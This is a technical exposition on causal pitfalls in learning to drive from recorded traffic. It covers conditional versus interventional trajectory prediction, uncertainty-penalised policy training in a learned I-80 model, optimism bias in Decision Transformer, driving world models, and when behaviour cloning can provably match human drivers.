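Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues built such a model at Waymo from recordings of 1.9 billion vehicles and described it in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). In each training scene they picked one car at random and, in 95% of cases, gave the model the car's actual future trajectory. The model then predicted where the nearby vehicles would go over the next 15 seconds. Providing one car's future trajectory reduced the average position error for the others by about 10%, from 3.486 to 3.142.

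That improvement doesn't show how much one car influences another. Tolstaya and colleagues give the example of two cars that slow down side by side because a traffic light changes. Each car's trajectory predicts the other's well, and they acknowledge that their model can't distinguish this correlation from causation. A planner that uses the model could therefore predict that braking will make cars in the next lane brake too. Their data include indicator signals, which highD and NGSIM lack, but the light changes after the model makes its prediction, so the change is still a hidden common cause.

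The same kind of error can arise even if the recordings contain everything the drivers reacted to. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, trace it to using a car's whole future trajectory as an input. The later part of a recorded trajectory is partly a response to what the other car did earlier. If a driver pulled out after two seconds, the other car had probably begun to slow down after one. A model that receives the entire trajectory at the start can use the pulling out as evidence that the other driver yielded.

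The numbers in this example are invented. A car plans to hold its speed for one second and then pull out in front of another car. In 400 of 1,000 recorded approaches, the other driver slows down during that first second. The recorded drivers pull out in 90% of those 400 approaches, but in only 5% of the other 600. If someone pulls out in front of a car that hasn't slowed, its driver still brakes in time in 70% of cases.

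The recordings then contain 390 cases of pulling out, 360 in front of a car that had slowed and 30 in front of one that hadn't. The other driver fails to make room in 9 of the 390, or 2.3%. If a self-driving car pulled out in all 1,000 approaches, the other driver would fail to make room in 180 of them, or 18%. The 2.3% is correct for human drivers, who wait to see what the other car does and pull out in only 39% of approaches, but it understates the risk for a car that has committed to pulling out in advance.

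A real planner revises its plan several times a second and could abandon the lane change when the other car doesn't slow down, so 18% overstates its risk. But it would then complete fewer lane changes than planned, whereas a planner that uses the 2.3% figure assumes both that the risk is low and that the lane change will succeed.

### Removing the evidence from the calculation

Write hₜ for the other car's position and speed at step t, and rₜ for those of the planning car. Given the starting state, the probability of a whole recorded encounter is a product over the steps:

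P(h, r) = Πₜ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) × P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The left factor in each step is the other driver's reaction, and the right factor (90% or 5% in the example) is the reaction of the human who drove in the planning car's place. Conditioning on a planned trajectory r keeps both factors, so it gives more weight to movements of the other car that would have led a human to drive the plan.

Under an intervention the planning car follows r whatever the other car does, so the right factors drop out:

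P(h | do(r)) = Πₜ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

This is the same as removing the arrows into the action in a causal diagram. Tang and colleagues call the task *interventional behaviour prediction*. The model still takes the plan as an input, but each predicted step may depend only on the part of the plan that has already happened by then.

The researchers compared the two calculations in a simulation of two cars heading for the same collision point. Both cars start 15 metres from it, the human's at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. Instead, the robot accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. Under the conditional distribution, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers simulated the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when they did, they often began to brake much later than under the conditional distribution.

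They then used nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, to look for the error in an existing prediction model, Trajectron++. As it generates its prediction, Trajectron++ receives the planning car's future trajectory one step at a time, which is harmless. But it also receives a summary of the whole six-second trajectory before it chooses what the other driver will do. The researchers removed that summary and compared the two versions.

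The researchers used Shapley values to measure the leak, calculating how much each two-second part of the plan improved the prediction for the first two seconds. Shapley values average an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. In the original model, the first part of the plan reduced the average position error by 0.0148, and the two later parts reduced it by 0.0049 and 0.0044, so almost 40% of the improvement came from movements planned for after those two seconds. Without the summary, the three reductions were 0.0053, 0.0000 and 0.0000.

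The ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this problem. For the best of six predictions, both versions had an average position error of 1.61, compared with 1.73 for a model that doesn't receive the plan. The original improved on that model by 13.4% on a score based on the probability given to what really happened, while the corrected version improved by only 4.8%. A benchmark would therefore rank the faulty model higher. Tang and colleagues explain that such scoring always favours conditional models, because the recorded drivers did react to the traffic and nobody intervened. They propose first testing whether later parts of the plan affect earlier predictions, then comparing accuracy only among models where they don't.

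Passing that test doesn't make a model causal. The factor P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) still comes from recordings, so it is biased if both drivers reacted to something the recordings omit, just as the effect of braking is biased without the indicator light. Indicators also complicate the test. A driver who is about to pull out often signals first, and the car behind may make room in response to the signal. In footage that doesn't show the indicators, the car behind appears to react to a movement that hasn't happened yet. A self-driving car that copies the movement without signalling will get less room than the recorded driver did.

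Planners still use conditional prediction. *INTERACT* (2026) makes an existing traffic model, SMART, account for the planned trajectory without retraining, which is possible because SMART generates traffic one step at a time. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a model learns to predict all the cars together and the planner then overrides the movements of its own car. Some earlier researchers, they point out, had already done this while trying to approximate the conditional distribution, and their method was safer than using that distribution itself.

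### A policy trained inside a model of I-80

Engineers can use a traffic model to train a policy in advance instead of querying the model while driving. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, did this with NGSIM's I-80 footage, and their policy never drove during training. They used 80% of 5,596 vehicle tracks for training. For each car at each moment, they drew a small image of the lane markings and surrounding cars, and added the car's position and velocity. The action is the car's acceleration and change of steering angle.

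Their traffic model predicts the next state from the recent states, the action and a *latent variable* z:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(s₁:ₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

The latent variable z represents whatever the other inputs don't determine, such as whether a neighbouring car is about to change lanes. For each value of z, the model predicts a sharp image of one possible future. Without z, it averages over the possible futures, and its images get blurrier the further ahead it predicts.

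During training, a second network computes z using the true next state. A penalty keeps its outputs close to a fixed probability distribution, the *prior*, from which the model draws z after training. The true next state contains the effect of the driver's action, so the second network can pass that effect to the model through z, and the model can then learn to ignore the action itself. A policy trained in such a model gets little information about the effects of its own steering and braking.

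Henaff and colleagues address this using *z-dropout*. With some probability, they replace the chosen z with a random draw from the prior, which contains no information about what happened next. In those cases the model can reduce its error only by using the action and the earlier states, so it learns to respond to the action.

Training starts from a recorded situation. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and this repeats for many steps. The policy is then adjusted to reduce a total cost, which rises when the car gets close to others or overlaps a lane marking. Because every step is differentiable, one can calculate how a small change in an early action would affect the cost several steps later.

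A policy that trains this way will find the model's mistakes. In states unlike any in the footage, the model's predictions are arbitrary, and some of them happen to look very safe. On the road the car would discover the error, but here the model never gets new data. Henaff and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uncertainty, so that the policy minimises

Σ [C(ŝ) + λU(ŝ)]

where C is the driving cost, U is the uncertainty and λ is 0.5. To calculate U, they run the model several times with different random parts of the network switched off, and add up the variances of the predictions. The versions agree where the training data constrain them and disagree elsewhere. The penalty applies only when the disagreement is above its average on the training data.

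The policies were tested on tracks kept out of training. A policy succeeded if it reached the end of the filmed road without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Penalty, latent variable and z-dropout | 74.8% |
| Penalty and latent variable, no z-dropout | 71.8% |
| Penalty, no latent variable | 69.1% |
| Matching recorded trajectories, no latent variable | 63.7% |
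| No training: constant speed and direction | 16.2% |
| Copying the driver's single actions | 7.3% |
| No penalty, with or without the latent variable | 0% |

The penalty makes by far the largest difference. In a separate comparison, the policy without it had a lower predicted cost than the policy with it (0.05 against 0.13), but its uncertainty was 1,081 against 0.4. It drove 15 metres on average before the test ended, compared with 169 metres for the penalised policy. So it had learned to reach states where the model underestimated the cost.

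Another experiment shows why z-dropout matters, although its effect looks small in the table. When the researchers trained policies using values of z that the second network had inferred from the recorded traffic, instead of random ones, the success rate fell from 72.1% to 30.8% with z-dropout and from 63.6% to 19.2% without it. They suggest that a sequence of inferred values contains so much information about the recorded driver's actions that the policy's own actions hardly change the predicted future.

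These were strong results for 2019, especially since the policy learned from only 45 minutes of traffic. The researchers noted that it still fell well short of the human drivers, all of whom reached the end of the road.

### What the uncertainty penalty can't detect

The penalty deals with covariate shift, in which the policy meets situations missing from the footage. It keeps the policy near situations and actions that the footage covers well. It cannot detect a hidden common cause, which is a variable missing from the data.

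In footage without indicator lights, keeping speed behind another car looks safer than it is. All the versions of the model learn the same low risk from this footage, so their predictions are similar and U is small. More footage would make the predictions even more similar. When a policy has to decide whether to brake for a car that is about to merge, the model therefore underestimates the risk of keeping speed and does so with high confidence, even though the situation closely resembles its training footage.

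The latent variable z doesn't solve this either. It could in principle represent the other driver's plan to merge, but after training the model samples z independently of the action. In the recordings, drivers' actions did depend on that plan, because they could see the other car's indicator. A model that fits the recordings with an independent z therefore has to represent the correlation between braking and merging as an effect of braking. Z-dropout can keep the latent variable from absorbing the action's effect, but it also encourages this mistake, because it forces the model to explain as much as possible through the action.

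None of Henaff and colleagues' comparisons tests whether the model predicts real drivers' reactions correctly. The success rate can't show this because the other cars in their evaluation follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. This makes the task harder in one respect, since nobody tries to avoid the policy's car, and a policy that counts on other drivers to make room will crash.

### Starting from a good outcome

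Another family of methods trains a *sequence model*, the kind of network behind language models, to continue a series of states, actions and rewards. One version, Decision Transformer, predicts the driver's next action from the past and from the *return*, the total reward the driver collects from then on. To make it drive well, the user sets the return to a high value and carries out the action the model predicts.

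By Bayes' rule, the model chooses actions with probability

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(R | s, a) × P(a | s)

where R is the requested return. This favours actions that drivers often took before getting that return, even if they depended on luck to get it.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0. The second gives 6 or 4, an average of 5. If the user asks for the highest return in the data, 10, the model always picks the first action, because only that action produced a 10.

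In causal terms, the return is a collider because the car's action and luck both affect it. Selecting only cases with a high return therefore makes the two correlated, which can happen even when the data has no hidden common cause. The model then predicts what another driver did by chance as if the car's action had caused it.

Villaflor and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that follows another. Half of the time, the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment; otherwise it speeds up and drives on. The follower can't predict which will happen. It gets a reward for distance and a penalty of 100 for a crash. When the researchers set Decision Transformer's target return to the highest in the data, it crashed every time the lead car braked, a success rate of 50%. When they set the target to the average return of the best controller in the data, it never crashed, but it was slow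 when the road was clear. A hand-tuned target worked better, though the researchers call it quite arbitrary, and tuning it that way on a real road would cause crashes.

The same problem affects Trajectory Transformer, which generates whole futures and searches for those with a high return, so it chooses the other car's behaviour along with its own. It was cautious and never crashed with its default settings, but with a wider search it sometimes picked the future in which both cars continued at full speed, and its success rate fell to 91.7%.

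Their solution is to train one model of the car's own behaviour and a separate model of everything else. Each has a few latent variables that can take two values, which gives at most 16 candidate behaviours for the car and 16 responses from the world. The planner calculates the return for every pair, finds the worst response to each behaviour, and picks the behaviour whose worst case is best:

maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ

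In the car-following task, this planner never crashed, and its average return was 78.5, almost the same as the 78.6 of the best controller in the data.

The advantage was smaller in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the researchers tested the methods in dense traffic in a town absent from the training data. The separated models completed 96.3% of routes, compared with 92.0% for Decision Transformer with the highest return, 96.0% with a tuned return and 95.3% for behaviour cloning. With only three training runs per method, these differences are too small to rank these methods with confidence. Implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of actions, beat them all with 99.0%.

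Separating the models stops the planner from choosing other drivers' behaviour, but the model of the world still learns from recorded responses to recorded actions. A hidden common cause can therefore still make a dangerous response look rare. Planning for the worst case offers some protection, because the planner considers every response the model can produce, however improbable. The drawback is that the car may wait for a gap that would be safe even under the most pessimistic prediction.

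*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that estimates where the return depends on chance without building a world model. It uses the mutual information between what happens next and the return. This addresses luck, but correcting for a hidden common cause would require information that the recordings don't contain.

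### World models in 2026

Recent *driving world models* generate video of what a car's cameras would record if the car followed a given trajectory. Developers use these videos to train and test driving policies, so the other cars in them need to respond realistically.

Some evaluations check only the car's own motion. *CtrlWAM* (2026), for example, reconstructs the car's movement from the generated video and compares it with the command. A model can score well on this measure even if the surrounding traffic responds incorrectly.

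*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the surrounding traffic directly. Its model first predicts the positions and velocities of the other vehicles, then generates video to match. Its average error for the other vehicles' positions was 9.6% lower on the Waymo dataset and 25.5% lower on nuPlan than that of Cosmos3, the best of the five other models tested. In 623 paired video comparisons, people preferred its version of the other vehicles' reactions 96.0% of the time.

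But the position errors compare predicted responses with recorded ones after the action that the recorded driver took. As Tang and colleagues showed, this kind of score favours models that treat the plan as evidence. ReactDrive also receives the whole planned trajectory before it predicts the other vehicles' first movements, the same design that caused the leak in Trajectron++. Human raters can notice a car that drives through another one, but they are much less likely to notice a driver who yields too readily, because making room looks realistic.

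Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, state that conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond the history that the model receives. A human driver who brakes for an unrecorded turn signal violates this condition.

Their experiment instead tests whether a model can reconstruct what would have happened in a particular episode if the car had driven differently. They created 186 cases in the CARLA simulator in which another car emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead, and ran each one again with a different action. Two existing world models scored 0.38 and 0.31 across all the cases, on a scale from 0 (the generated video omits the event) to 1 (the video reproduces it). When the researchers also used the video of the original run, the scores rose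 to 0.70 and 0.67.

The low scores are unsurprising, because the earlier frames may not show what the other car is about to do. A planner has to act before the later frames exist, so it needs the range of possible outcomes for each action, whereas an accident investigator can and should use the rest of the recording. The benchmark also can't measure whether other cars make room, because they follow fixed scripts.

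*BranchDrive* (2026) comes closer to what a planner needs. It starts a simulator repeatedly from the same situation, carries out a different action each time, and records what follows. A predictor that treats the plan as evidence of what other drivers will do should predict these outcomes badly, because the action no longer depends on what those drivers were going to do. However, the correct answers come from simulated drivers, and *BranchDrive* warns against treating those answers as exact causal effects in the real world.

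*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise argues that giving a model the action as an input isn't enough to determine how the world would respond to an action that nobody chose. To measure how real drivers would respond, researchers would have to choose the car's actions independently of the traffic, for instance by picking at random which of two safe gaps it enters. They could then compare the drivers' reactions with the model's predictions.

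## When copying a driver's single decision works and when it cannot

In behaviour cloning, the learner does not need to know what effect braking has, because it only has to reproduce the driver's choices. But in the indicator-light example, the light's absence from the footage distorts the copied policy as well as estimates of braking's effect.

The lead car's indicator is on in 20% of the invented clips. Drivers brake in 90% of those clips and 10% of the rest, or 26% overall. A clone trained on footage that doesn't show the light can't distinguish the two cases, so it brakes at random 26% of the time whether the light is on or off. This matches the drivers' overall rate, but the clone fails to brake with the light on in 14.8% of all approaches (0.2 × 0.74), compared with 2% for the drivers.

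With the earlier penalties (100 for not braking when another car merges in front, 5 for braking), drivers lose 3.9 per approach on average and the clone loses 11.4. The best policy that doesn't see the light is to always brake, which loses 5 per approach, so no method of copying would let the learner match the drivers without that information.

### The tail-light example

Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which a driver follows another car and reacts to its tail light. Let G stand for the recorded speeds and positions, L for the tail light, A for the driver's action and Y for the reward, each simplified to 0 or 1. The footage contains only G and A. The symbol ⊕ means *exclusive or*, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1:

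- L = G ⊕ U, where U is a hidden coin toss
- A = G ⊕ ¬L
- Y = A ⊕ G ⊕ L

G is also a fair coin toss, independent of U. The right action is 1 when G and L are equal and 0 when they differ, and taking the right action earns a reward of 1. The driver sees both G and L and follows this rule, so always earns 1.

Because of the coin toss U, G gives no information about L. In the footage, the driver therefore chooses each action half the time, whatever the value of G. A perfect clone does the same and earns 0.5 on average. Every other policy that uses only G also averages 0.5, since any action it picks is right half the time.

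### When a copy is guaranteed to match

Zhang and colleagues work out when a learner can be sure of matching the driver without observing the reward. They call the driver's performance *imitable* if the learner can use the recorded data to compute a policy that produces the same distribution of rewards as the driver in every model that fits the causal diagram. A model is a full set of structural equations, with probabilities for the noise. The policy may use only recorded inputs that the action doesn't affect.

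Their first theorem covers ordinary behaviour cloning. If the learner has every direct cause of the driver's action as an input, and no hidden cause affects both the action and another variable, then a policy that copies the driver's action probabilities for each combination of those inputs matches the driver's performance. Schulte and Poupart's result about ordinary conditional probabilities needs the same kind of condition. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the performance guarantees of existing imitation methods depend on the driver's and learner's inputs matching.

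The second theorem covers learners that lack some of the driver's inputs. It uses a *π-backdoor set*, a set of inputs available to the learner that blocks every backdoor path between action and reward. The driver's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. If one exists, the learner copies the driver's action probabilities given that set and ignores its other inputs.

Two equations show why a π-backdoor set Z is enough:

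- P(y) = Σ P(z) × P(a | z) × P(y | do(a), z)
- P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) × π(a | z) × P(y | do(a), z)

The first equation describes the driver's rewards. It multiplies how often each situation z occurs, how often the driver then takes action a, and how likely reward y is if someone sets the action to a in that situation. The last factor can contain do(a) because Z blocks every backdoor path, so within one situation the probability of the reward is the same whether the driver chose the action or someone set it. When the learner's policy replaces the driver's, only the middle factor changes. A clone sets π(a | z) equal to P(a | z), which makes the two equations the same. The first theorem is a special case, since the direct causes of an action block every backdoor path if the action has no other hidden causes.

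A π-backdoor set can omit things the driver looked at. In the earlier braking diagram, speeds, gap and brake light form one such set. Speeds, gap and the lead driver's decision K would form another if K were recorded, for instance from a radio signal that reported the lead car's braking, even if the driver behind never heard it.

A missing input is also harmless if it affects the reward only through the driver's action. When Zhang and colleagues remove the arrow from the tail light to the reward, the recorded speeds and positions become a π-backdoor set. The clone still lacks the light as an input and still brakes at different moments from the driver, but in that diagram the light doesn't affect the reward for braking at a given moment.

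The proof that imitation is impossible without a π-backdoor set uses a model in which imitation fails. Every hidden cause along the open path is a fair coin toss. Every other variable on the way to the reward is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each coin toss affects the reward by two routes, one of which may run through the driver's action. The two effects cancel out, so the driver always gets the good reward. When a policy sets the action, it cuts one of the routes, and a coin toss no longer cancels out and instead decides the reward. The learner's inputs mix the coin tosses in a way that gives no information about that one, so every policy gets the good reward only half of the time. Because imitability requires a match in every model that fits the diagram, this one model rules it out. The tail-light example is a model of the same kind.

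Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) show in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that checking a diagram requires testing only one set of inputs, which contains every available input that directly or indirectly causes the action or the reward. If that set leaves a backdoor path open, so does every other set. A smaller set may also pass, and is often preferable because the learner needs less data to estimate action probabilities for fewer combinations of inputs.

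Both theorems concern a single decision. A driver makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) covers this case.

### Matching the driver without knowing what actions do

Imitability is easy to confuse with identifiability. The effect of an action is *identifiable* if the learner can compute it uniquely from the recorded data and the causal assumptions. Zhang and colleagues use two small diagrams to show that either property can hold without the other.

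In one diagram, the action affects a recorded variable W, W affects the reward, and only the reward is hidden. The action might be how hard a driver presses the accelerator, and W the car's speed a moment later. The effect of the action on the reward isn't identifiable, because two models can fit all the recordings equally well and still assign different rewards to the same speed. But if the learner presses the accelerator as drivers do, it will produce the same speeds and therefore the same rewards, whatever those are.

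In the other diagram, someone has scored every clip, but a hidden cause U affects both the action and the reward. All of the action's influence still passes through W, so a method called the front-door formula can identify the action's effect from the recordings. Suppose the driver sees U and sets A = U, W = A, and the reward is 1 when W equals U. The driver always earns 1, but a learner that can't see U averages 0.5 with either action. No policy available to the learner can match the driver, even if the learner knows exactly what each policy would earn.

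Planning therefore requires knowing what each action leads to. Cloning does not, but the clone must have enough of the driver's information to act at the right moments.

### An extra input that makes the copy worse

An engineer who knows that something is missing from the footage may want to compensate by giving the learner everything else that was recorded. This can make the copy worse. In their highway experiment, Zhang and colleagues add a car in the lane to the left, and the footage records whether it brakes:

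```
F ────► A ────────────► Y
        ▲               ▲
        │               │
        L ────► B ◄──── R
```

F is the speed of the car in front, and the action A is the driver's own speed. B is the left car's braking, and Y is the reward. The tail light L and the weather R are hidden. F also affects Y, although the drawing doesn't show that arrow.

F alone is a π-backdoor set. The only other path from the action back to the reward is A ← L → B ← R → Y, and the collider B blocks it unless the learner uses B as an input. Knowing that the left car braked (B) makes the light (L) and the weather (R) informative about each other, so the learner's estimate of the driver's action in a given situation picks up a correlation with the weather.

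Zhang and colleagues first built a binary version without F. L and R are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.62. The driver's action equals L, the left car brakes only if L and R are both 1, and the reward is 1 if the action differs from R.

| | Driver | Clone without B | Clone with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

When B is 1, L and R must both be 1. The driver always chose 1 in those cases and earned no reward. The clone with B copies this mistake every time, while the clone without B sometimes avoids it by chance. When B is 0, L and R cannot both be 1, so the driver earned a reward in 76% of cases. The clone with B has learned how often the driver chose each action in those cases but doesn't observe L, so it earns a reward in only 47% of them.

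An engineer using ordinary validation, which compares inputs by how well they predict the recorded actions, would choose the wrong clone. Guessing the driver's more common action is right in 62% of cases without knowing B, the left car's braking, and in 76% when B is known. The engineer would therefore include B and cut the reward by more than a third.

For the highway version, the researchers kept this structure and took the speeds of the two cars from highD. They compared each clone's distribution of rewards with the driver's by summing the absolute differences in probability (the L1 distance). The distance was 0.0018 for the clone that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for the clone that also used the left car's braking. Since the reward has only two values, the second clone's probability of earning it was off by about 15 percentage points. Both clones reproduced the overall distribution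 of the driver's speeds well, so comparing speed distributions wouldn't have exposed the problem either.

The two speeds are the only real data in the experiment. The researchers constructed the light, the weather, the left car's braking and the reward to fit the diagram. They calculated the light from the gap between the two recorded speeds, although in the diagram the light is a cause of the driver's speed. They found the underlying equations with an automated search for cases in which using B does the most damage. The experiment confirms that the theorem holds with realistic speeds and trained neural networks, but it gives no evidence about how much a neighbouring car's braking misleads clones of real drivers.

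This diagram also differs from the original tail-light example, where the tail light affects the reward directly, so the path A ← L → Y stays open and no choice of inputs can repair the clone. Here the light affects the reward only through the driver's action, and leaving B out of the inputs solves the problem. On a real road, whatever switched on the tail light usually affects the outcome too. The left car's braking may also affect the outcome directly, for example by opening a space to move into. That would add an arrow from B to Y. Leaving B out would then leave A ← L → B → Y open, and including it would open the path through the weather, so the driver's performance would no longer be imitable.

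The same pattern appears in robotics. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot to copy an expert that walks through a maze. The expert knows which way its body faces. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass that responds to both the body's direction and a hidden wind. If the imitator uses the compass, it may learn to turn right whenever the needle points east, even though the wind caused both the compass reading and the turn in the demonstrations. It then walks into walls when the wind changes.

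### Matching a recorded stand-in for the reward

If a diagram has no π-backdoor set, no policy is guaranteed to match the driver in every model that fits the diagram. But many of those models do not fit the recordings. Zhang and colleagues therefore define *practical imitability*, which requires a match only in models that fit both the diagram and the recorded probabilities.

The learner still can't see the reward, so it needs to match something recorded instead. An *imitation surrogate* is a recorded variable, or a set of them, through which all of the action's influence on the reward passes. In the example diagram, the action A affects W, W affects the surrogate S, and S affects the reward, while a hidden cause U affects both A and S. Any policy that produces the driver's distribution of S also produces the driver's distribution of rewards, because S affects the reward in the same way under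 either policy.

The learner next has to predict how each action would change S. The hidden cause rules out a direct comparison, but U doesn't affect W except through the action, so the front-door formula applies:

P(s | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w | a) × Σ_a′ P(s | a′, w) × P(a′)

P(w | a) is the effect of the action on W. The inner sum is the effect of W on S, and it averages over the driver's recorded actions a′ to block the path through U. If the action and S each have two values, the policy that matches the driver chooses action 1 with probability

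π(a₁) = [P(s₁) − P(s₁ | do(a₀))] / [P(s₁ | do(a₁)) − P(s₁ | do(a₀))]

and action 0 otherwise. This is a probability only if the driver's P(s₁) lies between the values for the two actions. If the driver's coordination with the hidden cause gives a better result than either fixed action, the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, and no random mixture of the two actions matches.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a model where the driver chooses action 1 in 82% of cases and S is 1 in 24.4%. According to the front-door formula, S would be 1 in 24.4% of cases if the learner always chose action 1, and in 75.6% if it always chose action 0. Only always choosing action 1 therefore matches the driver's result. A clone that chooses action 1 in 82% of cases gets S = 1 in 33.6%. Since the reward here is the opposite of S, the clone gets a lower reward than the driver.

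They then replaced W with images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset. Each image has 784 pixels, so summing over all possible images is infeasible. Instead, they trained a small neural network for each variable in the diagram until the networks together reproduced the recorded data. Next, they replaced the action's network with a new policy and trained that policy until the resulting distribution of S matched the driver's. This works because an identifiable effect is the same in every model that fits the diagram and the data, so any such model can be used in place of the real one.

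The L1 distance between the resulting policy's reward distribution and the driver's was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for the clone. The researchers ran the experiment 16 times and discarded three runs in which the image networks collapsed. A user can detect such a collapse before deployment by looking at the generated images.

Sometimes the effect on the surrogate is identifiable only for policies that ignore certain inputs, again because one of those inputs is a collider. Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate together with such a restricted group of policies an *imitation instrument*, which differs from the ordinary instruments of statistics. Their algorithm searches for one as follows:

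1. Pick a group of policies, defined by the inputs they may use, for which the action's effect on the reward would be identifiable if the reward were recorded.
2. Find a smallest possible surrogate for that group.
3. Check that the effect of these policies on the surrogate is identifiable.
4. Look for a policy in the group that gives the surrogate the same distribution as in the recordings. If there is none, try the next surrogate or group.

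A policy that the algorithm returns comes with a guarantee. If it returns none, the researchers haven't proved that none exists.

On a highway, the action could be the following driver's braking, W the following car's speed a second later, and S the smallest gap over the next few seconds. The hidden cause is the lead driver's braking, which affects the gap but doesn't affect the following car's speed unless its driver responds. This example stops fitting the diagram when the road gets slippery, because grip affects both when the following driver brakes and how quickly the car slows.

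The surrogate must also include everything that counts towards the reward. In the indicator example, suppose an engineer knows the true effects of each action and tries to match only how often the lead car merges in front of a car that hasn't braked. This happens in 2.64% of the drivers' approaches. It would happen in 13.6% if the car never braked and in none if it always braked, so the matching policy brakes at random in 81% of approaches. This policy matches the drivers' merge rate, but when braking is also penalised, it loses 6.7 per approach, which is worse than the drivers' 3.9 and worse than always braking.

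### Who supplies the diagram

All of these guarantees require the engineer to know the causal diagram, but the footage can't determine the arrows that matter most. For example, the tail-light diagrams with and without an arrow from the light to the reward can produce exactly the same recordings, because neither the light nor the reward is recorded. Only the diagram without that arrow has a π-backdoor set.

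This objection is serious, but it also applies to ordinary behaviour cloning. Someone who clones drivers and expects a good result also assumes a diagram in which nothing hidden affects both action and reward. Zhang and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly, and they need only the diagram's arrows, not the equations behind them. Tagor and colleagues still require a known diagram six years later.

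Adding an arrow to the diagram can create paths but never remove them. If a diagram already has a backdoor path that no available input can block, a more complete diagram has it too, so the negative result for the tail light is hard to dispute. But a positive result relies on arrows being absent, so a single forgotten arrow can overturn it. For example, the advice to ignore the left car's braking holds only if that braking has no effect on the reward.

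### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

The impossibility proof uses coin tosses and exclusive-ors, which don't look much like traffic. Arguably, it only rules out a guarantee and doesn't show how badly a cloned policy would drive on a real road.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for the critic. They generated 100,000 random models with the front-door diagram and two values for each variable. Half were practically imitable, although the diagram has no π-backdoor set. Where an exact match existed, the reward distribution under naive cloning differed from the driver's by only 0.0147 on average, compared with 0.0016 for the causal method. In another test, they trained policies on 100 random models in which no exact match was possible, and the average reward was still within about 0.02 of the driver's.

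But random models probably make the clone look better than it would on a real highway. People watch tail lights and indicators because these signals predict danger, so the hidden information on a highway is what a driver most needs to act well. The clone in the indicator example loses nearly three times as much as the drivers, even though the example uses no exclusive-ors. A guarantee that covers the worst case is also worth having for a car, and Zhang and colleagues defend their definition on this ground.

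The definition also requires the learner to match the driver's distribution of rewards exactly, so doing better does not count as imitation. Suppose the drivers in the indicator example were inattentive and braked only 30% of the time when the light was on. They would lose 10.5 per approach, and a car that always brakes would easily beat them without seeing the light. Their performance would still count as impossible to imitate from that diagram. The theorem is therefore little help in judging whether a learner can drive acceptably when the drivers it learns from are poor.

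Later work does not require an exact match. In the maze experiment, the imitator never learns which way its body faces, so exact imitation isn't guaranteed. Tagor and colleagues report that a clone that ignores the compass still reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the smaller maze. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert sees from noise that nobody sees, and proves an upper limit on how far its imitator falls short of the expert. This limit relies on added assumptions about which earlier observations can serve as ordinary instruments.

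Another approach is to give the learner more information about the causes. Jamshidi and colleagues use *context-specific independence*, the fact that some causal arrows matter only in certain situations. In their driving example, the data omit the speed limit, which affects both the driver's speed and the reward. A clone then averages over roads with different limits, and may take a winding road too fast or hold up traffic on a highway. In heavy traffic, however, drivers can't reach the limit anyway, so the arrow from the limit to their speed disappears and cloning works.

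To use this, the engineer labels each arrow with the situations in which it disappears. The algorithm draws a separate diagram for every situation and looks for a π-backdoor set in each. Provided that only other context variables affect those situations, the driver's performance is imitable overall if and only if every diagram has such a set. The speed-limit example is therefore still not imitable overall, because the arrow remains in light traffic. An engineer could use the clone in traffic jams and rely on something else when the road clears.

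This extra knowledge makes the check harder. The ordinary test needs one set of inputs, but Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the version with labelled arrows is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. In random diagrams with up to hundreds of variables, labels that depended on just three variables significantly increased the share of diagrams that were imitable.

They also combine the labels with surrogates and test the result on a simulated company whose prices depend on hidden demand except in a recession. The expert earned an average reward of 1.367, their policy 1.358, and two naive clones 1.194 and 1.193. They generated the data from the same labelled diagram that they gave the algorithm, so the test shows how well the policy can do with correct labels but not how an engineer would get them.

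An engineer can get some labels from data, but can't confirm from footage without speed limits that drivers ignore the limit in heavy traffic. highD's files list the limits, so an engineer could check that label there. But when the limits are available, it is simpler to give them to the learner as an input.

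## Copying a sequence of decisions

A driver closing in on slower traffic repeatedly decides whether to brake, and each decision changes the speeds and gaps that the next one depends on. Applying the single-decision criterion to each action separately ignores that a clone's early mistake can change what its later inputs mean, and that a later action can sometimes cancel the mistake.

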